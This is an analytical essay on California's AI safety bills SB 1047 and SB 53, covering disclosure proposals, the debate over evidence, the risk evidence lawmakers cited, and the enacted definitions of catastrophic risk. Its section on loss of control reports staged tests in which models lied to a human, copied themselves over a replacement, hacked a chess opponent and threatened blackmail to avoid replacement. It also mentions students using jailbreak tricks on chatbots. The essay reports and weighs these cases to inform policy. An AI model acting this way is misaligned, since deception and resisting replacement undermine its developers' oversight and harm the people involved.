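The working group's main proposal was that the law should help produce evidence when it is scarce. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades large developers on disclosure, gave them an average of 31 percent for information about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that developers publish more about their safety practices and the tests they run before release.

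The working group also wanted outsiders to be able to check what the companies published. Many companies' terms of service prohibit outsiders from probing their models for dangers, so researchers who do so risk bans or lawsuits. The group recommended legal protection for those who test in good faith. It also suggested protecting employees who report serious risks even when the company has broken no law. For example, releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal.

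Finally, the group proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those for aircraft faults and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The state would start with a short list of reportable harms to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports.

These reporting systems have weaknesses. People often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it, and federal officials expected a similar system for cyberattacks to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Incident reports are also of limited use against a catastrophe that has never happened. They can reveal near misses, such as a model escaping a test environment, but only if someone notices them and understands what they mean.

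### What waiting costs

The case for acting early depends on what the rules would cost, how likely the danger is and what legislators would learn by waiting. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A legislature is considering disclosure rules that would cost developers and the state $50 million a year. It is planning for the next ten years and does not know which of these is true:

- **AI is dangerous.** Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The rules would reduce the chance by a tenth, averting $100 million of expected loss a year. After subtracting their cost, the state gains $50 million a year.
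- **AI is safe.** There is no chance of such a disaster, and the rules waste $50 million a year.

Suppose outside research will settle the question in two years whatever the legislature does. If AI is dangerous, waiting gives up two years of benefits from regulation, worth $100 million. If AI is safe, acting now wastes $100 million before the rules are repealed. So the legislature should act now only if it thinks AI is more likely than not to be dangerous.

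Other assumptions give very different answers. Acting now is justified if the chance that AI is dangerous is at least L / (L + G), where L is the loss from acting now if AI is safe and G is the gain from acting now if it is dangerous.

| Assumption | Gain from acting now if AI is dangerous | Loss from acting now if AI is safe | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting settles the question, and the legislature can repeal the rules | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
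| The same, but the legislature can never repeal the rules | $100 million | $500 million | 83% |
| Only the rules would settle the question, and the legislature can repeal them | $500 million | $100 million | 17% |
| Waiting settles the question and repeal is possible, but a disaster costs $100 billion | $1.9 billion | $100 million | 5% |

Legislators should be surer before passing a rule they could not undo if it turned out to be bad, but they should act on a smaller chance of a disaster that nobody could undo. For example, the $100 billion in the last row might be $10 billion of damage every year for a decade, because thieves have published a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

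The third row shows the working group's argument in numbers. When companies hold the evidence, a legislature that waits may learn very little, and disclosure rules are worth having partly because legislators can learn from them. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in climate economics, where waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

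A disclosure law resembles a pilot project, which a company runs to learn something before committing more money. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on how companies adopt AI, cautions that a pilot makes sense only if the downside is limited and a real decision follows. A legislature gains little from a disclosure law if it never reads the disclosures or would never repeal a useless rule.

The example also assumes that disclosure reduces the danger by a tenth, but nobody knows the true figure. If disclosure prevented no harm, the rules' only benefit would be what legislators learned from them. The probability of danger is just as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues reported that some experts thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months. Reasonable people could therefore put different estimates into the same calculation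 and reach opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the fullest argument against waiting for proof in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They think the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. A clean safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

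Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

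SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive under their distinction, and Newsom had a respectable case for wanting more evidence before imposing it. He had a much weaker case against requiring published protocols, audits and incident reports, which would have supplied some of that evidence. A California governor has to sign or veto such a bill as a whole, so he could not keep these requirements and reject the ban.

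Casper and colleagues also compared recent calls for evidence with delaying tactics used by the tobacco and oil industries. They placed a 2024 letter to Newsom beside testimony on smoking from 1965 and a climate paper from 1990. In the letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised SB 1047's emphasis on "hypothetical risks". The wording is very similar, but tobacco's defenders were disputing evidence that existed, while Lofgren correctly wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

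They had a stronger case when they criticised an article that called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Five of its seventeen authors, including Li and Ion Stoica, had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. Bommasani was the article's first author, and in the California report he and his co-authors cited Casper and colleagues to support laws that generate evidence. By mid-2025 the two camps disagreed more about stronger rules than about disclosure.

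The sceptics' best argument is that the probability of catastrophe is too uncertain to base a law on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. Advocates could use such estimates to justify almost any law. In the example above, raising the assumed loss to $1 trillion lowers the required chance of danger to half a percent, and an advocate can always assume a larger loss.

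But a legislature that refuses to estimate the danger must still decide whether to regulate. If it waits, it is acting as though the danger were too unlikely to justify the rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from international law that a threat could, in theory, require precautionary regulation even if scientists dispute whether it exists. That principle can support a light reporting duty more easily than a burdensome ban, since almost any new technology might conceivably cause a disaster.

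Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of regulation until the marginal risks were understood. The working group also considered marginal risk central, but thought the lack of understanding was a reason to gather evidence. Casado's position would make sense if companies and universities were likely to produce that evidence on their own, but the transparency scores suggest that companies were unlikely to do so.

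Process rules have drawbacks that Casper and colleagues underestimate. They called the downside of a registration duty, some extra paperwork, "practically negligible". But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a game between companies and warns that safety duties placed only on general-purpose developers may give a "free pass" to firms that adapt their models for risky uses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators treat AI tests like crash tests for cars, although good scores do not show that a model will be safe after release. Publishing such scores could create the false sense of security that Newsom feared.

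Companies can also overwhelm officials with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A state that requires disclosure therefore needs staff who can tell when a long safety document leaves out an important test.

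## The evidence California lawmakers cited in 2025

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill based on the working group's advice. For a hearing on July 16, Assembly staff collected evidence that frontier models might one day cause a catastrophe. A year earlier, staff had opened their analysis of SB 1047 with a warning from AI company employees. The new analysis, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), also cited experiments, laboratory tests and documents in which developers described their own models as close to dangerous.

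Staff acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive. They separated harms AI had already caused, such as deepfakes and privacy violations, from "more speculative risks" such as mass harm by malicious users. They wrote that experts disagreed about loss of control over AI partly because the body of evidence was "small, albeit growing". They relied mostly on the first International AI Safety Report for evidence about cyberattacks.

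The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0 in May, so the July analysis could not have influenced that vote. The Assembly committee had the analysis when it approved the bill 10 to 0.

### The MIT classroom exercise

The evidence on biological weapons came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in which students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group used one computer to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. They could also use search engines on their own devices.

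The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and pointed the groups towards published methods and commercial suppliers. The chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third was never refused.

Soice and colleagues called this a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. Nobody tried to make anything, and the chatbots missed an important obstacle to producing one of the viruses. The researchers concluded that chatbots "cannot yet" walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. But they predicted in the abstract that chatbots would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, which is a strong claim to base on a one-hour classroom exercise.

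The exercise also had no comparison group using only search engines, so it could not measure marginal risk. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines did. It gave a reason to expect that they eventually would: a chatbot can point out something the user did not know to ask about. Its example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis for the failure is that the cult's lead scientist, a trained virologist, confused a bacterium with the toxin it produces.

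Assembly staff overstated what the chatbots did in the exercise. They wrote that the chatbots had generated detailed protocols and helped the students understand how to disperse the pathogens most effectively. According to the original paper, the chatbots directed students to published protocols, and the students had no time to ask for help in following one. The paper reports no advice on dispersal.

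### The drug-design model

On chemical weapons, staff cited a 2022 experiment by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how it came about. A Swiss government institute invited Ekins's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a conference about how others might misuse drug-discovery AI. The researchers had not considered the possibility before.

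The company had a model that generates molecules and scores them using other models' predictions of whether each would work as a drug and be toxic. The scoring normally penalises toxicity, but the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met their target score. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

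Nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model towards a harmful goal, not that the resulting molecules were toxic. Staff described them as "40,000 potential chemical warfare agents", where "potential" is an important qualifier.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough of them. This is a good objection on marginal risk. Someone planning a chemical attack already has known agents to choose from, and still has to obtain the ingredients and make the weapon without getting caught or killed. A longer list of candidates helps with none of that.

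A bigger problem with using this experiment to support SB 53 is that the bill would not have covered the model. Both the July draft and the enacted text apply only to very large general-purpose models, and the company's model did one specialised job. If the experiment supports any regulation, it supports rules for small specialised models, which Newsom had raised in his veto message and which SB 53 does not cover.

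Specialised models have improved since then. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that models trained on biological data have designed working proteins that do not exist in nature. Researchers have also used these models to help generate new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some scientists worry that the same approach could work for viruses that infect people. Most of these models probably fall outside California's law too.

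Ekins recommended limits on access to such tools, more ethics training, and some regulation. But he also wondered whether restrictions on AI might become part of a broader attack on science, and whether his team should have published the work at all.

### Tests in which models deceived and cheated

Staff collected five examples under the heading of loss of control:

- A program learning to play a boat-racing video game found that it could score more points by circling a harbour and crashing into other boats than by winning the race.
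- During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When asked whether it was a bot, it replied that it was a human with impaired vision.
- A model that was due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer where the new version was supposed to go.
- Some models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program to make it forfeit.
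- Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model responded with blackmail.

The boat race shows that a program can optimize for the score it is given instead of the result its designers wanted, which engineers had known for years. It involved no deception. The other four cases are more relevant to a law about language models, because in each a model found an improper way around an obstacle.

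But researchers had set up the obstacles. In tests like these, they typically give a model a goal, put something in its way and leave a dishonest solution available. If the model takes it, the test shows that the model can behave that way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The study behind the replacement example is appropriately titled *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*.

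The engineer and the affair in the blackmail test were also fictional. In July, staff wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer". They corrected this to "indicated an intent to blackmail" in a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on September 11. They did not change their description of the MIT exercise.

Bommasani and colleagues had been more careful about such results in the California Report, describing the effects as "currently benign" and noting that test environments often differ greatly from the real world. Models can often recognise a test, and if they behave well for that reason, the results look too reassuring. The results could also look too alarming if a model recognises an obviously invented story and plays its part.

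These tests were still useful to legislators. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could call the idea of a model resisting its developer science fiction. By 2025, several laboratories had seen a version of this behavior, though only in staged conditions. That is a good reason to require developers to publish the results of their own tests, but it is much weaker evidence that a model will escape control and kill more than 50 people, since none of the five examples injured anyone.

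The enacted law treats staged tests in much the same way. Under the text AGORA reproduces, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. A developer that saw the blackmail result today would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

### The developers' own warnings

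Staff also quoted two warnings from the models' developers. Both came from the California Report, which quoted the technical documents that developers publish with new models.

Google's document for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned cyberattacks. Google had defined a "critical capability level" as the point where a model could help significantly with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more. It had also set a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. The model had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months.

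When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it warned that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI classed that capability as high risk and expected its models to reach it in the near future.

Both companies were forecasting, and neither claimed that its current model was dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. But they had much more evidence than the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They had tested particular models, defined in advance what would worry them and given a rough date.

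Bommasani and colleagues had also collected warnings from Anthropic that staff did not quote. In February 2025, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

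Staff used the Google and OpenAI quotations to argue that developers should publish the thresholds they used to judge danger, so that outsiders could test models against them. Wiener agreed to amendments that required this and also made a developer notify the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of its thresholds. The enacted law kept the duty to describe thresholds and summarise test results, but it no longer treats crossing a threshold as a reportable incident. The state may therefore learn that a model has reached a level its developer considers dangerous only when the developer publishes that information on its website.

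#### Why the warnings carried weight

The bill's sponsors emphasized these admissions, writing in a letter to the committee that "large AI developers themselves warn" of serious risks from their systems. Such warnings are more credible because a company selling a chatbot would normally prefer customers, insurers and regulators to think it was harmless. Courts use similar reasoning. They usually exclude secondhand statements but often admit one that damages the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely invent facts that hurt them.

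The warnings also helped to answer the complaint that lawmakers were regulating imaginary threats. Chamber of Progress had said this of SB 1047, and it told the committee that SB 53 covered "hypothetical scenarios that may not reflect real-world AI capabilities". By then, Google and OpenAI had measured the capabilities of existing models and found them close to levels that worried their own staff. These findings made it harder to call the capabilities hypothetical, although the catastrophe itself still was.

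CalChamber, the industry group that had led the opposition in 2024, had changed its emphasis. It still called SB 53's definitions vague, but it also complained that the bill ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". CalChamber conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters by arguing about which models are risky.

Sceptics think a warning like this is really an advertisement, because a model that can almost help a novice make a biological weapon sounds very powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. A developer may also welcome regulation that costs it little and its rivals more. Anthropic wrote in its September letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, so supporting the bill was not much of a sacrifice. It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete,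 which may well be true.

The advertising theory plausibly explains a chief executive's speech about the coming of superhuman AI. It explains a paragraph deep in a technical document less well, particularly when the company then pays for the safeguards it said it might need, as Anthropic did. Safeguards are expensive, and they annoy customers when they block legitimate questions.

A bigger concern for legislators is that the developers set the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results themselves. A company could exaggerate a danger to look impressive, or set its threshold just above what its latest model can do, and outsiders cannot easily tell. This makes the warnings weaker evidence than an independent test, though still stronger than an executive's opinion.

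### What later tests found

On July 17, 2025, the day after the committee's hearing, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and, as it had forecast, treated the model as having reached the high-risk threshold in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Bommasani and colleagues reported that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in testing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

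This evidence is far stronger than an hour's work by three groups of students, but it has the same gap. A high score in virology shows that a model knows a great deal, but an attacker needs more than knowledge, and written tests can miss the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to infer the most important step from safer tasks. Being unable to rule out the risk is a sensible reason to add a safeguard, but legislators can't learn from it how likely an attack has become.

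The evidence on cyberattacks became more direct, because models can attack a computer without a laboratory. By autumn 2026, Google and other developers had confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. These break-ins support the concern behind Google's 2025 warning, but they do not by themselves show that attacks have become ten times cheaper.

The developers' warnings cited in the July analysis, which sceptics had the most reason to distrust, therefore proved more reliable than the MIT exercise or the drug-design experiment. Staff would have made a stronger case by giving more space to the companies' test results and less to the older demonstrations.

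### From "growing evidence" to "there is concern"

The legislative findings in the July draft stated that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless developers took care. The findings in the law Newsom signed in September stated only that "there is concern" about this.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "There is growing evidence" that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic risks" | "There is concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" |
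| What policy should balance | AI's benefits and its "material risks" | AI's benefits and "the potential for material risks" |
| Companies' private research | Can create a "significant information asymmetry" | Public trust would benefit from access to information about AI capabilities |
| Companies' existing practice | Developers have "voluntarily committed" to safety protocols | Major developers publish frameworks, but not all reporting is "consistent and sufficient" |

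"There is concern" is much easier to defend than "growing evidence" because it is a claim about people rather than about AI. Someone could try to refute "growing evidence" by examining the studies, but even if every study were worthless, nobody who had followed the debate could deny that many experts were concerned.

The July wording was a little stronger than its source. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the International AI Safety Report, had listed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The drafters kept "growing" and dropped "unclear". Restoring the word would have fixed this, but the final version removed the reference to evidence as well.

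The findings became stronger in some respects. As the last row of the table shows, the legislature first praised voluntary promises and later complained that they were not enough. The enacted text also states that mandatory, standardised reporting is "required", and it adds a finding that the California Report and testimony at legislative hearings reflect advances in AI capabilities that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". The legislature still cited the evidence but no longer endorsed it in its own words. The argument for the law now relied more on the public's limited knowledge of the models than on the danger they posed.

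The staff analyses give no reason for the change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including lower penalties and no independent audits, but the list does not include the findings. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the Senate's final vote, does not explain the new wording either. It even reprints a statement from Wiener's office that the California Report had emphasised "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm".

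The most likely explanation is that the softer wording was another concession. Wiener could give up a phrase in the findings without directly changing what developers must do, while he negotiated over audits and penalties. The change would also have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, a year after he demanded a law based on evidence. But this is a guess, and a drafter may simply have thought "concern" was more accurate.

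Staff probably had not lost confidence in the evidence. Their September analysis repeats the July account of the experiments almost word for word, including the phrase about a "small, albeit growing" body of evidence. It omits the quotations from Google and OpenAI, but staff had used those in July to argue for particular amendments, and by September they had dropped the whole discussion of those amendments.

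## How California's 2025 law defines catastrophe

The duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what large developers' frameworks and risk summaries must cover. The law also bars all frontier developers from making materially false statements about such risks. Its findings impose no duties, and a developer can ignore any danger outside the definition without breaking SB 53.

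In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if all of these are true:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on a frontier model, which includes storing it or using it internally, would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
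- In that incident, the model would do one of three things that the law lists.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold, so an attack that badly burned 51 people would qualify even if they all survived. Committee staff left out injuries when they summarised the threshold as "more than 50 deaths". The law does not define "serious injury".

Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data should count as well as destroyed buildings. A fall in share value does not count. If a model's attack on a bank did $200 million of damage and cut the value of bank shares by $20 billion, the attack would not reach the threshold.

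Wiener's first version of the bill set thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. Amendments in July 2025 halved the number of people to 50, and staff gave no reason. The new thresholds imply that one death or serious injury matters as much as $20 million of property, up from $10 million.

Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, though everyone can tell that 40 deaths fall short of it. But developers have to apply the number to events that have not happened, which is hard because the same chemical release might injure 5 people or 500, depending on the wind.

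### The listed conduct and the exclusions

To meet the definition, a frontier model has to do at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
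- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the weapons clause, an attack counts even if a terrorist directs every step and uses the model only as a tool, provided the model's help was good enough. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when the model acts more or less alone.

The list of crimes is hard to apply to an AI model because whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind, and the law does not explain how to determine a model's. A court could ask what state of mind it would infer if a human had taken the same steps. But killing someone through carelessness is not usually murder, so a model that carelessly opened a dam and drowned 60 people would probably fall outside the clause, unless it had also evaded someone's control.

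The law excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, with a baseline that sensibly leaves out existing AI models.

The meaning of "substantially similar" is less clear when the facts are public but scattered across fifty scientific papers. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the danger was that a model could combine such information and guide a user through it. On that view, a step-by-step guide is quite different from the fifty papers, but a developer could argue otherwise.

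Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with four AI companies two months before the law passed. But California has little power to regulate the federal government, so the exclusion limits the law less than it seems to.

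The last exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### Critical safety incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state, and most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt. The law lists four:

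- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

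The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as an incident if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Deception is the only listed incident that requires no harm.

The law's treatment of theft is strange, because if a dangerous model's weights were stolen, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was injured, and by then nobody could get the weights back. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

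The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not fill the gap, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a biological weapon. Read literally, the law does not require the developer to report this if the weapon has not yet harmed anyone, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

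Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal some dangers before anyone is hurt, but they don't have to describe a particular theft or escape.

#### The separate rules for whistleblowers

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the rest of the law does. Stolen weights count if they lead to property loss, and the chapter includes models below the compute threshold. The definition affects who is protected, because the chapter covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents.

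The law protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee's belief does not have to be correct, and nobody has to have been hurt. San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it reported that these employees are protected only after an injury or death, unless they can predict a catastrophe.

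The newspaper made a stronger case when it criticised late amendments that removed contractors, board members and most ordinary employees from the chapter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also reasonably argues that the definition of catastrophic risk sets a high bar. The first of those grounds does not protect an engineer who reasonably expects a model to kill 30 people.

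### From the July draft to the enacted law

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the July 8 draft for its hearing that month. Almost every part of the definitions changed before the bill became law.

| Subject | July 8 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that count together | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
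| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen or altered weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
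| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The lower casualty threshold widened the law. It was added in July, when the committee was also strengthening the bill in other ways. Most of the narrowing came in early September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on September 2 and 5, and the legislature passed the bill on September 13. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, held another hearing on September 11 because the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor", according to CalMatters' transcript.

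The bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7. The Senate, which had approved the earlier version unanimously, accepted the changes by 29 to 8.

It is hard to find out who asked for each change. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. The lobbyists' published letters show what else the companies wanted.

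### Four invented cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular events. In each of these cases, the model is a frontier model.

| Event | Catastrophic under the enacted law? | Reportable under the enacted law? | July 8 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man uses expert-level help from a model in a chemical attack that seriously injures 55 people | Yes | Yes | Not catastrophic, because it injures too few people |
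| A gang directs a cyberattack using code a model wrote, causing $2 billion of damage | No | No | Catastrophic and reportable |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's network, costing it $3 million | No | Probably not | Reportable if the developer had lost control |
| A model causes thirty separate incidents over a year, with two deaths in each | No | Yes, if it was out of control | Not catastrophic, but reportable on the same condition |

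The chemical attack counts even though a human planned it and nobody died. But only serious injuries count toward the total. If five of the victims had only sore eyes, the total would fall to 50, and the law requires more than 50. The developer could also argue that the man might have found much the same instructions in a library, or that the model's help made no material difference.

The gang's cyberattack does not count, however much damage it does, because people directed it. The July 8 draft would have covered it as assistance. In September, committee staff still justified the definition partly by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, although writing the code was no longer enough to meet the definition.

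This leaves out a form of misuse that had already appeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that several companies had found people using their models for cyberattacks. Many real attacks may fall between the gang's and a fully autonomous one. Suppose a criminal chooses a target, and the model then finds a weakness, breaks in and steals the data on its own. The law does not specify whether choosing the target counts as meaningful oversight.

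An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If an agent breaks into a company's network on its own and causes $3 million in damage without injuring anyone, its conduct is on the law's list, but the damage is only 0.3 percent of the $1 billion property threshold. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

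A small break-in by an AI agent can still be evidence of a large risk. The agent's developer might reasonably conclude that a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable, and its framework might then require new precautions. But the state could remain unaware of the break-in, a gap that California lawmakers returned to in 2026.

If the thirty incidents happened at chemical plants, where a model escaped its operators' control and killed two workers each time, the total would be 60 deaths, but the law would still treat each incident separately. The developer would have to report all thirty because a loss of control had caused death. The developer would not have to report any of them if the model had instead stayed under control and given thirty hospitals bad advice.

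The version the committee approved in July might have treated the plant deaths as a catastrophe, because it had already lowered the threshold to 50 people and still covered a "course of conduct".

The enacted law does not define an incident either. If one faulty update made the model fail at all thirty plants within an hour, a court might call that a single incident. After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, the leaseholder and its insurers fought for years over whether the two plane crashes were one insured event or two, and juries gave different answers for different insurers.

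### The objection that the definitions are vague

Chamber of Progress told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was "vague and overreaching". Its letter also called the bill's scenarios "hypothetical".

In its letter, Chamber of Progress partly describes the wrong draft of the bill. It cites section numbers from the July 8 draft and notes that "catastrophic risk" had replaced "critical risk", so it had seen the new text. But it objects to the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the July 8 definition, and to a $100 million compute-cost threshold from the bill's early version. The July 8 draft used a threshold of 10^26 operations instead.

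Even after that draft was replaced, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter in a floor analysis alongside the September 2 version. Legislators could therefore read a complaint about a compute-cost threshold in a document that described a different test.

Chamber of Progress also made an objection that did apply to the bill. It feared that companies might face liability or investigation over assumptions about what a model might enable, and it thought "evasion of human control" was too abstract without technical criteria. The enacted law still has no such criteria, but it does not make a developer liable simply because its model poses a catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains about this, writing that a company could find a substantial risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Only the company's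 own framework might require it to act.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade groups that engaged more closely with the text. In July it made several complaints about the definitions:

- "Catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapped confusingly.
- Existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack" or commit a crime with "limited human intervention".
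- The words "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted "single incident" and greatly expanded the bill.
- The definition should leave out publicly available data, federal operations, nonmaterial contributions, blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats.
- Developers should not have to report incidents involving models that other companies had modified and controlled.

The coalition got much of what it wanted. The legislature merged dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk, deleted the words about assistance and schemes, and added exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and nonmaterial contributions. The law still covered extortion, theft by false pretence and a narrower set of cyberattacks. In September, the coalition was still asking for a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

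These changes narrowed the law more than they clarified it. "No meaningful human oversight" covers fewer events than "limited human intervention", but it is no easier to apply. Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" removed a category of harm. It did not resolve a contradiction, because a law can cover several alternatives.

In a September letter, the coalition called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in SB 53's whistleblower chapter inherently subjective. In the same letter, it cited existing laws that protect employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety" as evidence that California did not need a new one. If the phrase works in those laws, it is hard to see why nearly identical wording would be unworkable in SB 53.

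### Whether a court would find the law too vague

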